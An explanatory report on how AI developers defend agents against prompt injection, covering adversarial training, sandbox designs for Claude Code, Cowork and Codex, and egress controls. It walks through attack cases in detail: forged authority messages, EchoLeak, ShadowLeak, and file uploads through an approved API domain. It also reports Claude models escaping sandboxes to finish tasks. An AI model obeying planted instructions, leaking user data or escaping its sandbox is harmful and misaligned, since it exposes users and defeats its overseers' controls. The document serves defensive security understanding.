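A model learns in training to respect the ranking, but no software enforces it. An attacker can still forge a higher rank, for instance by making a line in the invoice look like a message from the system or the clerk.

### Training against an attacker

Companies look for such weaknesses before outsiders do, and train the model on what they find. The method, adversarial training, is a loop:

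1. An attacker, either a person or another model, plants an instruction in a simulated email, file or web page.
2. The agent attempts the user's task, and a grader checks whether it followed the planted instruction.
3. Successful attacks become training data. The developer rewards the model for ignoring them and completing the task.
4. The attacker tries again on the improved model.

In late 2025 OpenAI used an automated attacker on the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the attacker could test an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the wording before settling on it. One email it wrote made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI trained a new version of the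 agent on attacks from this system and released it to all Atlas users.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor that trained alongside the models it attacked. Training rewarded GPT-Red for each successful attack, and the defending models for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios not used in its training, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

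OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals. But Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a separate benchmark of indirect injections, where attackers beat Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the older GPT-5.5. The tests differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's figure, but it does suggest that resistance to the attacker used in training may not carry over to others.

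Anthropic's loop draws on more varied attackers. In November 2025 the company was already rewarding Claude for refusing injections in simulated web pages. It now keeps a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library, and it informs the training of later models and of the probes.

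The probes need this updating. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the browser from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic later wrote a harder test using attacks from professional testers. On that test, the best safeguards from November 2025 reduced the rate for the same model only from 17.6% to 16.7%, apparently because the old probes had learned to recognise the old attacks. Attacks on newer Claude models with retrained probes and a model that reviews actions had success rates at or near zero, though again these were attacks Anthropic already knows about.

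### What Google learned from Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind has published an unusually detailed account of this kind of training, though it covers models that Google has since replaced. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) began with simulated conversations that contained private data, such as a passport number. They used automated attackers to find injections that made Gemini reveal the data.

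Google produced examples of good behaviour by adding a warning after the untrusted text that told Gemini not to expose private information. Google kept the responses in which Gemini ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. It then trained Gemini on those responses without the warning, so that the model would learn to behave as if the warning were there.

They ran new attacks on the resulting model, Gemini 2.5, and compared it with Gemini 2.0. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

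| Method of attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random-looking text (Beam Search) | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |
| Natural language (Actor Critic) | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Natural language (TAP) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |

The training nearly eliminated gibberish attacks. It helped much less against attacks written in fluent language, and the strongest attack still almost always worked when it came through the tool the model had not trained with. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability may have offset some of the training's benefit, since a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack.

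When the researchers reused attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, which made the model look much safer than it was. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that defences tested only on fixed attacks give a false sense of security.

Adding the warning back at the end of the prompt reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%. The position seems to matter, because similar advice placed before the untrusted text had little effect. Such a warning can also block legitimate actions. For example, an assistant told never to reveal private information cannot send a passport number to the user's own travel agent.

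Gavish describes how Google continues to catalogue new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. Software generates variants of each attack, and Google uses them to retrain its classifiers and train later Gemini models. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no figures.

### The impossibility argument

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that better training of this kind can solve the problem. They object to the premise of most such training, that a model should separate instructions from data and ignore any instructions in the data. Agents often have to act on what they read in a document. For example, an email might state that the head of department has approved a travel refund. An agent that ignores this statement will fail to pay a legitimate claim, but one that trusts it will let anyone get a refund by writing the same sentence.

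They also state the argument formally. Suppose the clerk's invoice contains a claim that the finance director has agreed to send the bank details to the supplier's auditor. The claim could be true, or an attacker could have made it up. If the assistant can't check, it has the same information in both cases and must send the details with the same probability, *p*. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so training can reduce one only by increasing the other.

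In one experiment, an attacker model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had not authorised it to send anything. Ordinary emails claiming authority worked less than 1% of the time. But the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios when it had three parallel attempts, each with up to 15 rounds of revision. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user, which Claude accepted as the user's own instruction.

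Training can make things worse. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama with extra training to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, ordinary Llama sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. Neither model sent anything in response to a set of cruder injections, but SecAlign reported only 54.6% of them to the user, compared with Llama's 89.8%. The researchers suspect that SecAlign had learned to react to the typical form of an injection rather than to what the user had allowed.

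Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the proof has limits. It applies only to claims the agent cannot check, and it does not show that every product will face such claims. An agent might be able to check a claim by asking the user, looking up a record or verifying a digital signature. The clerk's case poses little dilemma, because a summary never requires sending bank details and refusing to send them does no harm. The problem becomes serious when people give agents broader jobs, though clear limits still help. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, GPT-5.4 contacted outsiders without permission in 34% of scenarios, but never did so once the user had stated that outside messages needed approval.

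Schneier accepts that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but says developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A commenter on the post disputes that general prevention is impossible, arguing that a different model design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. Reducing the success rate of attacks is valuable even without a guarantee of stopping them all. If an attacker sends the same invoice to 10,000 companies, cutting the success rate from 10% to 0.1% reduces the expected number of victims from 1,000 to 10.

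A low attack success rate gives a company less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. At 0.1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from failures should do better. Microsoft therefore advises developers to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it.

After 6,000 attempts to attack one system had failed, Willison (2026) still recommended against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. This caution is reasonable because 6,000 failures are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 1 in 2,000, and they provide little evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has tried.

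## Sandboxes: limiting which files and programs an agent can reach

Developers can limit the damage even if the model sometimes obeys a planted instruction. Suppose the clerk's assistant writes a short program to extract the totals from the invoice, and the hidden line causes it to add a search for bank details on the computer. Normally the program would run with the clerk's rights and could open any file the clerk can. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network that an agent's code can reach. Inside one, the same program might be able to reach the invoice but no other sensitive data.

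A sandbox is useful even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic wants it to limit harm from careless users and misbehaving models as well as hostile documents. The company has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task, so the sandbox's limits can't depend on the agent's cooperation.

### What enforces the boundary

An agent's application can inspect a command before running it, but it has no control over the programs that the command then starts. NVIDIA's AI red team, staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, say in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* that attackers exploit this by having an approved tool call a forbidden one. They want the limits enforced beneath the application. OpenAI does this by having the operating system launch a command with reduced permissions, which every program the command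 starts inherits, as Wiesen describes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

| Enforced by | How it works | What the agent's code shares with the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The system starts each command with reduced rights, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux. | The kernel, and often most of the files |
| Container | The code gets its own file system, plus any folders that someone adds. | The kernel, unless a layer such as gVisor stands in between |
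| Virtual machine | Software imitates a separate computer with its own operating system. | The hardware, and any folders that someone adds |

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs go through it to open a file or connect to a network. If a sandbox shares the computer's kernel, code that exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the whole machine. NVIDIA therefore recommends virtual machines. It considers gVisor, which handles the code's requests in a separate kernel, better than sharing the computer's kernel but possibly weaker than a virtual machine. Virtual machines add some delay, though NVIDIA says it is often modest compared with the wait for the model.

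The hidden line in the invoice can cause harm without a kernel flaw if the sandbox already contains the bank details. For the clerk, the choice of files to put in the sandbox matters at least as much as how hard the sandbox is to escape.

### Why a sandbox doesn't protect the mailbox

A connector lets an AI product read from or write to another service, such as a mailbox or a shared drive. Connectors usually run outside the sandbox. If the hidden line causes the model to request that an email be sent, the application sends it without running any of the agent's own code, so the sandbox has nothing to restrict.

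Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, written for US government agencies reviewing Claude's desktop application, describes a virtual machine that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and any code Claude writes. The agent loop, file tools, web-fetching tool and connectors run outside this sandbox, in the desktop application, under separate controls. The list of approved network addresses covers the sandboxed code and web fetching but not the connectors. OpenAI's *Permissions* sets out a similar division in Codex, where the file and network rules govern commands on the user's computer, while connectors and browser use have their own controls.

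*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's access to tools and its execution of actions as separate boundaries, each of which can fail on its own. A company could therefore run its invoice assistant in a strong sandbox and still leak bank details through an email account the assistant can use.

A sandbox can indirectly make a connector safer by keeping its login token away from the agent's code. Code that can read the token can contact the mail service directly, bypassing the email tool. Without the token, the agent has to use the tool, where the developer can limit what the agent does or ask the clerk to approve each message.

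### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contained three products. The designs differ mainly in how much of the user's computer the agent needs and how much the company trusts the user to judge the agent's actions.

| | claude.ai | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Operating-system sandbox on the user's computer | Virtual machine on the user's computer |
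| Files within reach | Temporary files for one session | Nearly everything for reading, the project folder for writing | A folder the user selects, plus Claude's settings folder |
| Credentials | Any on the user's computer are out of reach | On the same computer, and readable unless someone blocks them | In the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine |
| Assumed user | Anyone, since the user makes no security decisions | A developer who can read shell commands | An office worker who can't |
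| Main cost | No lasting workspace | Reliance on the user's judgement | Starting a whole virtual machine |

Code run in the claude.ai container never touches the user's computer, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and its customers from one another. If the clerk uploads the invoice there, a program that searches for bank details will find only what the clerk has provided in that session. The agent can't do much either, because it can't open the clerk's folders and loses its workspace when the session ends.

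Claude Code needs more access because developers use it to edit and test software on their own machines. At first it asked for permission before every write, command or network connection, and many users soon stopped reading the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude Code can run commands without asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox restricts both files and the network. Code with unrestricted network access can send away any password it finds. It can also escape the sandbox by tampering with the system if it is able to change any file.

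In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic promised that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". But its documentation now warns that any sandbox with network access can leak what the agent can read, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still alter the code in it. The built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools run outside it, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers, helper programs that give an agent extra tools. To confine all of these, a developer has to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

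Cowork is the closest of the three to the clerk's assistant. Anthropic built it for general office work and didn't expect its users to judge whether a shell command was safe, so it wanted a boundary that required nothing from them. Inside the virtual machine, the agent can see the selected folder but not the rest of the computer. The virtual machine also receives a token limited to one session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's own login.

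Cowork offers three kinds of folder access: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Read-only access is enough to summarise an invoice. The software must also check where any shortcuts in the folder lead, since they can point to files outside it. The sandbox still lets the agent read everything in the folder, including the company's bank details if the clerk selects a general accounts folder that contains them.

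### Moving the agent loop

Claude Code has a process outside its sandbox that decides, command by command, whether to apply the sandbox's restrictions. A persuasive injection or a tired user can cause that process to exempt a command. In the first version of Cowork, the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine along with the code. There was no such outside process, so nothing in Cowork could grant an exemption.

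With the loop inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left code execution in the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the fault. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine, updates to it tended to break them, and some needed to reach a database or other program on the user's computer.

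Anthropic says the change to the loop had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. But Claude's file and web tools now also run outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the application's permission system decides which folders those tools may open. Anthropic warns elsewhere that the software a company builds itself is often its weakest layer of defence. For example, when files leaked from Cowork through an approved network address, the virtual machine worked, but Anthropic's own filter let the data out. The new arrangement is more reliable but depends more on software Anthropic built itself.

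By October 2026 Anthropic had changed the design again. Cowork sessions now run in the cloud by default, with the loop and the code together in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. Connector tokens never enter this sandbox. The local version remains for existing desktop deployments. A cloud session can open a file on the clerk's computer only through the Claude desktop application, while the application is online, and only in folders the clerk has connected. The agent then processes the file on Anthropic's servers. An organisation that prefers local sessions can turn off cloud sessions.

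### OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT

Codex, like Claude Code, runs on the developer's computer. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Codex's sandbox applies automatically in the standard permissions mode. Claude Code users have to turn theirs on, unless their employer does it for them.

The two products also behave differently when the sandbox doesn't work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An employer can change a setting so that Claude Code won't start without the sandbox. On a Mac, Codex won't run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen restrictions. Users of either product can approve exceptions, and Codex has a full-access mode that removes the sandbox.

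Windows was harder for OpenAI. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, the Windows version had no sandbox, so users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything. The team rejected three existing Windows features:

- AppContainer suits applications that know in advance what they need to access, whereas Codex may use almost any program a developer has installed.
- Windows Sandbox provides a disposable desktop that lacks the developer's own files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it.
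- Integrity labels would have opened the project folder to every low-trust program on the computer, including ones unrelated to Codex.

The team's first prototype limited file changes effectively, but its network restrictions were weak. It changed settings so that common tools would try to connect through a dead address. A hostile program could ignore those settings and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". In the current design, Codex creates separate Windows user accounts for its commands, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which the team had hoped to avoid.

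OpenAI also runs coding tasks in its own containers, and its *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases. During setup, the container can go online to install software and can use any secrets the developer supplied. The system removes the secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent has no internet access unless the developer enables it.

OpenAI has published less about the container that ordinary ChatGPT runs code in. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that the container had received a major upgrade in January, but he could find no documentation for it. His experiments, in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, showed that code could not make general requests to the internet, although it could install software through OpenAI's internal servers. In a later forum post, *ChatGPT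 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user complained that the container still had no network access and that ChatGPT kept trying to use the network anyway.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks, is closer to Cowork. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* says the web and mobile versions run in the cloud and can't directly open files on the user's computer. The desktop version can open them if the user allows it. So the clerk's choice of version affects what a planted instruction could reach, though a connected mailbox is a risk in either.

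Google and Microsoft supply some of the technology in these designs. Google created gVisor, and Cowork's virtual machine on Windows uses Microsoft's Hyper-V. These facts don't show how either company confines its own agents.

### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code. Its red team says that together they block the simple attacks it has seen in practice. The table compares these controls, and a fourth that NVIDIA only recommends, with those of the two coding agents.

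| NVIDIA's control | Codex by default | Claude Code with its sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Block network connections except to known safe places (mandatory) | No network access | Asks about each new address |
| Block writes outside the working folder (mandatory) | Yes, unless the user approves | Yes, unless the user approves or changes the settings |
| Block writes to configuration files (mandatory) | Makes its own settings folder and the Git folder read-only | Blocks several, such as Git hooks |
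| Block reads outside the working folder (recommended) | No | No |

Configuration files need extra protection because they control what other programs do. An agent confined to one folder could write a hook into a project's settings, and the hook might later run outside the sandbox, possibly on the computer of anyone who downloads the project. NVIDIA says that only the user should be able to change these files, by hand, and that the agent should be blocked from changing them even with the user's approval.

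This rule isn't always easy for products to follow. Claude Code needs write access to its own settings folder, even when a developer runs all of it inside Anthropic's sandbox program. Anthropic advises blocking the sensitive files in that folder individually, because a hostile session could otherwise add a hook that runs without a sandbox at the next launch.

By default, Codex and Claude Code both let commands read most of the computer, though users can add limits. This may be acceptable for a coding agent with no network access, because it can't send a stolen password anywhere. It is much riskier for an assistant with a mailbox, because the assistant could read the bank details with a shell command inside the sandbox and then send them through the connector outside it. NVIDIA wrote its list with coding agents in mind, and it would be wrong to treat limits on reading as optional for the clerk's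 assistant.

### Settings that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic. Three of them let someone else's project run code before the developer had agreed to trust it. The simplest worked like this:

1. A developer downloads a project to review a proposed change.
2. The project includes a Claude Code settings file, in which the attacker has defined a hook.
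3. Claude Code reads the settings as it starts up, and the hook runs.
4. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

The model played no part in this, so no detector or training could have helped. A sandbox that applies only to the agent's shell commands would not have helped either, because hooks run outside it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the computer. A boundary has to be in place before the software processes anything from a stranger, including the agent's configuration files.

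### The phished employee

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, an employee ran a prompt in Claude Code with instructions to read the file holding a developer's passwords for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and post them to an outside address. Claude nearly always complied, and Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same instructions would have too.

Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the password file out of reach or by blocking the outgoing request. By default, its sandbox lets commands read that file. It does make Claude Code ask before contacting a new address, but the person answering would have been the employee who had just agreed to run the prompt. An employer can fix both problems by blocking access to the file and to any address it has not approved in advance.

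When Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent read it.

A safer approach is to keep passwords away from the agent altogether. Claude Code's cloud version does this for GitHub, where many developers store their code. The sandbox holds only a limited credential, which it presents to a separate program outside. That program checks the request, including which branch of the project the agent is trying to change, then adds the real token and sends the request to GitHub, so the agent never sees the token.

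OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similar broker to developers who build their own agents. It warns that moving a password from a secure store into the sandbox still exposes it to the agent's code. But a broker doesn't make an approved action harmless. If the agent has permission to change a supplier's payment details, an attacker may be able to make it do so without learning any password.

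### Security software that couldn't see inside

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When they evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why the EDR software couldn't show what Claude was doing. Claude was running inside a virtual machine, which the software could detect only as a single process, so it couldn't inspect the files and commands inside.

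Isolation keeps an agent from seeing the rest of the computer, but it also keeps security software from seeing what the agent does, and stronger isolation can make this worse. An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary processes on the computer, where EDR has a better chance of seeing them. Moving Cowork to the cloud didn't solve the problem. Anthropic says EDR can't observe those sessions either.

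Administrators can export event logs from Cowork, but Anthropic acknowledges that reviewing events afterwards is no substitute for live monitoring.

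## Controlling what data can leave

Suppose the clerk's assistant has read the hidden line, obeyed it and found the company's bank details. The attacker has nothing until those details leave the company. Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, and is the last step of many prompt injection attacks. OpenAI says most attacks it sees against ChatGPT try to take private information from a conversation and send it to a third party. Developers therefore defend this step separately with egress controls, which are rules outside the model that restrict outbound network requests and work even if the attacker has completely fooled the model.

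Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops an attacker from stealing the data this way. An assistant that summarises invoices has to read untrusted content and is much less useful without company data, so its ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

Egress controls only stop leaks. They would not stop the assistant from deleting a file or changing a supplier's payment details in the company's own accounts system.

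### How a web address carries data

A browser that opens a web address sends the whole address to the website, and websites commonly log these requests. Opening an address that ends in "logo.png?account=12345678" requests a logo and also gives the site an account number. The attacker doesn't need the page to load properly, because the number is already in the log.

So a planted instruction can steal data by getting the assistant to write an address with the data inside, provided that something then requests that address. Microsoft describes four routes out:

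- Remote images. The assistant's answer includes a picture stored on the attacker's server. The clerk's browser requests the picture in order to display the answer, without a click.
- Links. The answer includes a link, and the data leaves if the clerk clicks on it.
- Tool calls. The agent sends the data itself, for example by writing it to a public code repository.
- Covert channels. The attacker watches for some visible effect of a tool call. Whether the call happens can reveal one bit of information, such as a yes or a no.

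Link previews can let data leak without anyone clicking a link. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can open a link as soon as it appears in a chat, to show a preview of the page. The security company PromptArmor warns that an agent that replies through such an app can leak data the moment its message arrives, and that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default on Telegram. Willison (2024) notes that developers can prevent this on Slack, where a program that posts messages can turn off previews for its own links.

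### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and files. They named it EchoLeak. Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the data had to leave through its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past one protection after another:

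1. An outsider sent the employee an email with planted instructions. Microsoft's classifier missed them because they looked like an ordinary business request to a human reader.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and followed the instructions to put sensitive details into a web address in its answer.
3. A filter was supposed to remove outside links from answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed an alternative one.
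4. The address belonged to an image, so the employee's browser tried to load it automatically.
5. The browser had a list of domains from which it could load images, and the attacker's server wasn't on it. A Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent the request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker.

The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave no clue to the source of the problem.

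Aim Security told SC Media that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips the alternative links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts, which is safer but could make it miss information the employee needs.

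Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a live AI product. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI and Microsoft two years earlier, in 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May. EchoLeak was new because it got around restrictions of this kind.

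### ShadowLeak

ShadowLeak, the attack that used a fake email about a restructuring, leaked data without using the employee's browser. It targeted ChatGPT's deep research feature, an agent that reads websites or a connected mailbox and writes a report. The agent followed the planted instructions, found the employee's name and address in the mailbox, and opened the attacker's URL with those details included in it.

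The request came from OpenAI's servers without passing through the employee's browser or the company's firewall, so neither an image rule in the browser nor the firewall could block it. Radware's researchers said the attack left no evidence on the customer's network.

According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI had fixed it by early August and marked the case resolved on 3 September. Radware saw no sign that attackers had used the flaw. Its researchers demonstrated the attack with Gmail but said it could also work through other connectors, such as Google Drive or SharePoint.

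### Safe Url

OpenAI's main defence against leaks of this kind is a check called Safe Url. Rehberger first noticed a version of it in ChatGPT in December 2023. He later found ways around it, and the Mac and iPhone apps did not have it. He noticed a stricter version around August 2025, about when OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak.

One alternative is a list of trusted websites, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why this is not a complete solution. First, many legitimate sites redirect visitors to other addresses, so a request can start at a trusted site and end at the attacker's. Second, a strict list leaves out most of the web, so users would see frequent warnings about harmless sites and might learn to click through them.

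OpenAI instead checks the exact address:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, Safe Url looks for an exact match in the crawler's records.
3. If there is a match, the agent loads the page or image.
4. If there is no match, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning says that the link may contain information from the conversation and displays the address.

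Rehberger understands that ChatGPT also accepts any address that the user has typed into the chat.

In the invoice case, the attacker wants the assistant to open an address that ends in the company's account number. The crawler has almost certainly never recorded that address, because the attacker couldn't publish it without knowing the number. The check would fail, so the assistant would not open the page unless the clerk approved.

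Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in deep research. OpenAI takes a similar approach to small applications that ChatGPT builds or runs. They run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user about them.

OpenAI claims only that the check keeps an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself. A page that passes may still contain lies or planted instructions. The check also doesn't cover emails the assistant sends through a connector, since sending them doesn't require opening a web address.

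Even for web addresses, some information can get out. Rehberger points out that an attacker can use public pages as a code, with each page standing for a letter or number. Every page is in the crawler's records, so every request passes. One choice among 1,000 pages can convey three digits, so an eight-digit account number would take three visits. Copying a long contract this way would be very slow. Rehberger says that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem, and suggests keeping an agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session. That would limit long leaks but not short ones.

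Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of a new feature. The gaps in the Mac and iPhone apps make this a reasonable concern. Still, Rehberger considers Safe Url a significant improvement.

Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. In ordinary Claude chats, the tool could open only exact addresses that the user had entered, that a web search had returned or that appeared on a page Claude had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul got past this rule by using links on fetched pages to leak data one letter at a time. Paul built a website whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter, and gave Claude an innocent-sounding reason to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's log revealed the user's name, home city and employer.

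Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. It stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This fixes the problem but makes Claude less useful for research, since reading the web ordinarily involves following links from one page to the next.

### Lockdown Mode

Some users would rather lose features than accept the remaining risk. OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026, mainly for executives and security teams, and said most users didn't need it. On 4 June it began extending the setting to personal accounts and self-managed small-business accounts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026).

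In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. These copies may be out of date. ChatGPT may not display images in its regular answers, and it can't fetch them from the web. It can't download files for analysis, though users can still upload their own. Deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, don't work. Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

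Connectors are harder to restrict because many people need them for their work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, administrators decide which connectors and actions to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* ranks these choices by risk. The examples in the last column apply its ranking to the clerk's assistant.

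| OpenAI's rating | Type of action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Anything through an app that the company doesn't trust | Reading invoices through an unknown add-on |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when an outsider might see the result | Sending an email |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Adding a note to a private accounts file |
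| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | Searching the mailbox |
| Medium | Searching an index that administrators manage | Searching a stored index of the shared drive |

OpenAI does not classify anything as low-risk. Reading does not create a message an attacker can see, but it can supply the private data that another action then leaks. The clerk's employer could sensibly let the assistant search the mailbox but not send anything.

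Planted instructions can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode. The hidden line in an uploaded invoice could still put false payment details in the summary, as in Barracuda's example. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode stops every leak, since data could still get out through an allowed connector or an unexpected combination of features. Users of personal and self-managed business accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat.

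Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT does not change network access in Codex, so a developer who handles confidential code has to restrict Codex separately.

OpenAI puts "Elevated Risk" labels on certain features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex that carry risks the industry can't yet fully address, most often prompt injection. A developer who gives Codex network access sees the label next to the setting, with an explanation of the risk, but the label doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* says that the company offers these features outside its standard warranties. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it considers the feature safe enough for general use.

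### The approved address that accepted stolen files

Anthropic learned from its own web address that an approved domain can still let data out. In 2025 it gave the code that Claude runs limited network access, mainly so that Claude could install software. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed access to a short list of domains. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reports noticing that the first entry was Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programs use Claude.

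Anyone with an Anthropic account can upload files to the API's storage service using an API key, a kind of password that identifies the account. Rehberger put instructions and his own key in a document. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's private data to a file and used the key to upload it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes. Claude often refused in later attempts, apparently because the key looked suspicious, but Rehberger found a way around the refusals.

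Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying it concerned model safety, not security. Five days later, after he had published his findings, the company told him that its reporting programme covered such leaks and that it shouldn't have closed the case. As a fix, Rehberger had already proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

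The flaw was still there when Anthropic launched Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack on a folder of property documents. The user uploaded a Word file that claimed to teach Claude a useful skill but contained instructions in tiny white text. Cowork then sent a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account, without asking for approval at any point.

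That demonstration used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's weakest model at the time. PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, then the strongest, to leak customer records in a different scenario. A better model might have refused more often, but data could still have left by the same route.

Anthropic explained the failure in May. Cowork needs the company's API to run, so its egress filter correctly approved the API's domain. The filter checked only the destination of each request, which was the same whether the files went to the user's account or the attacker's.

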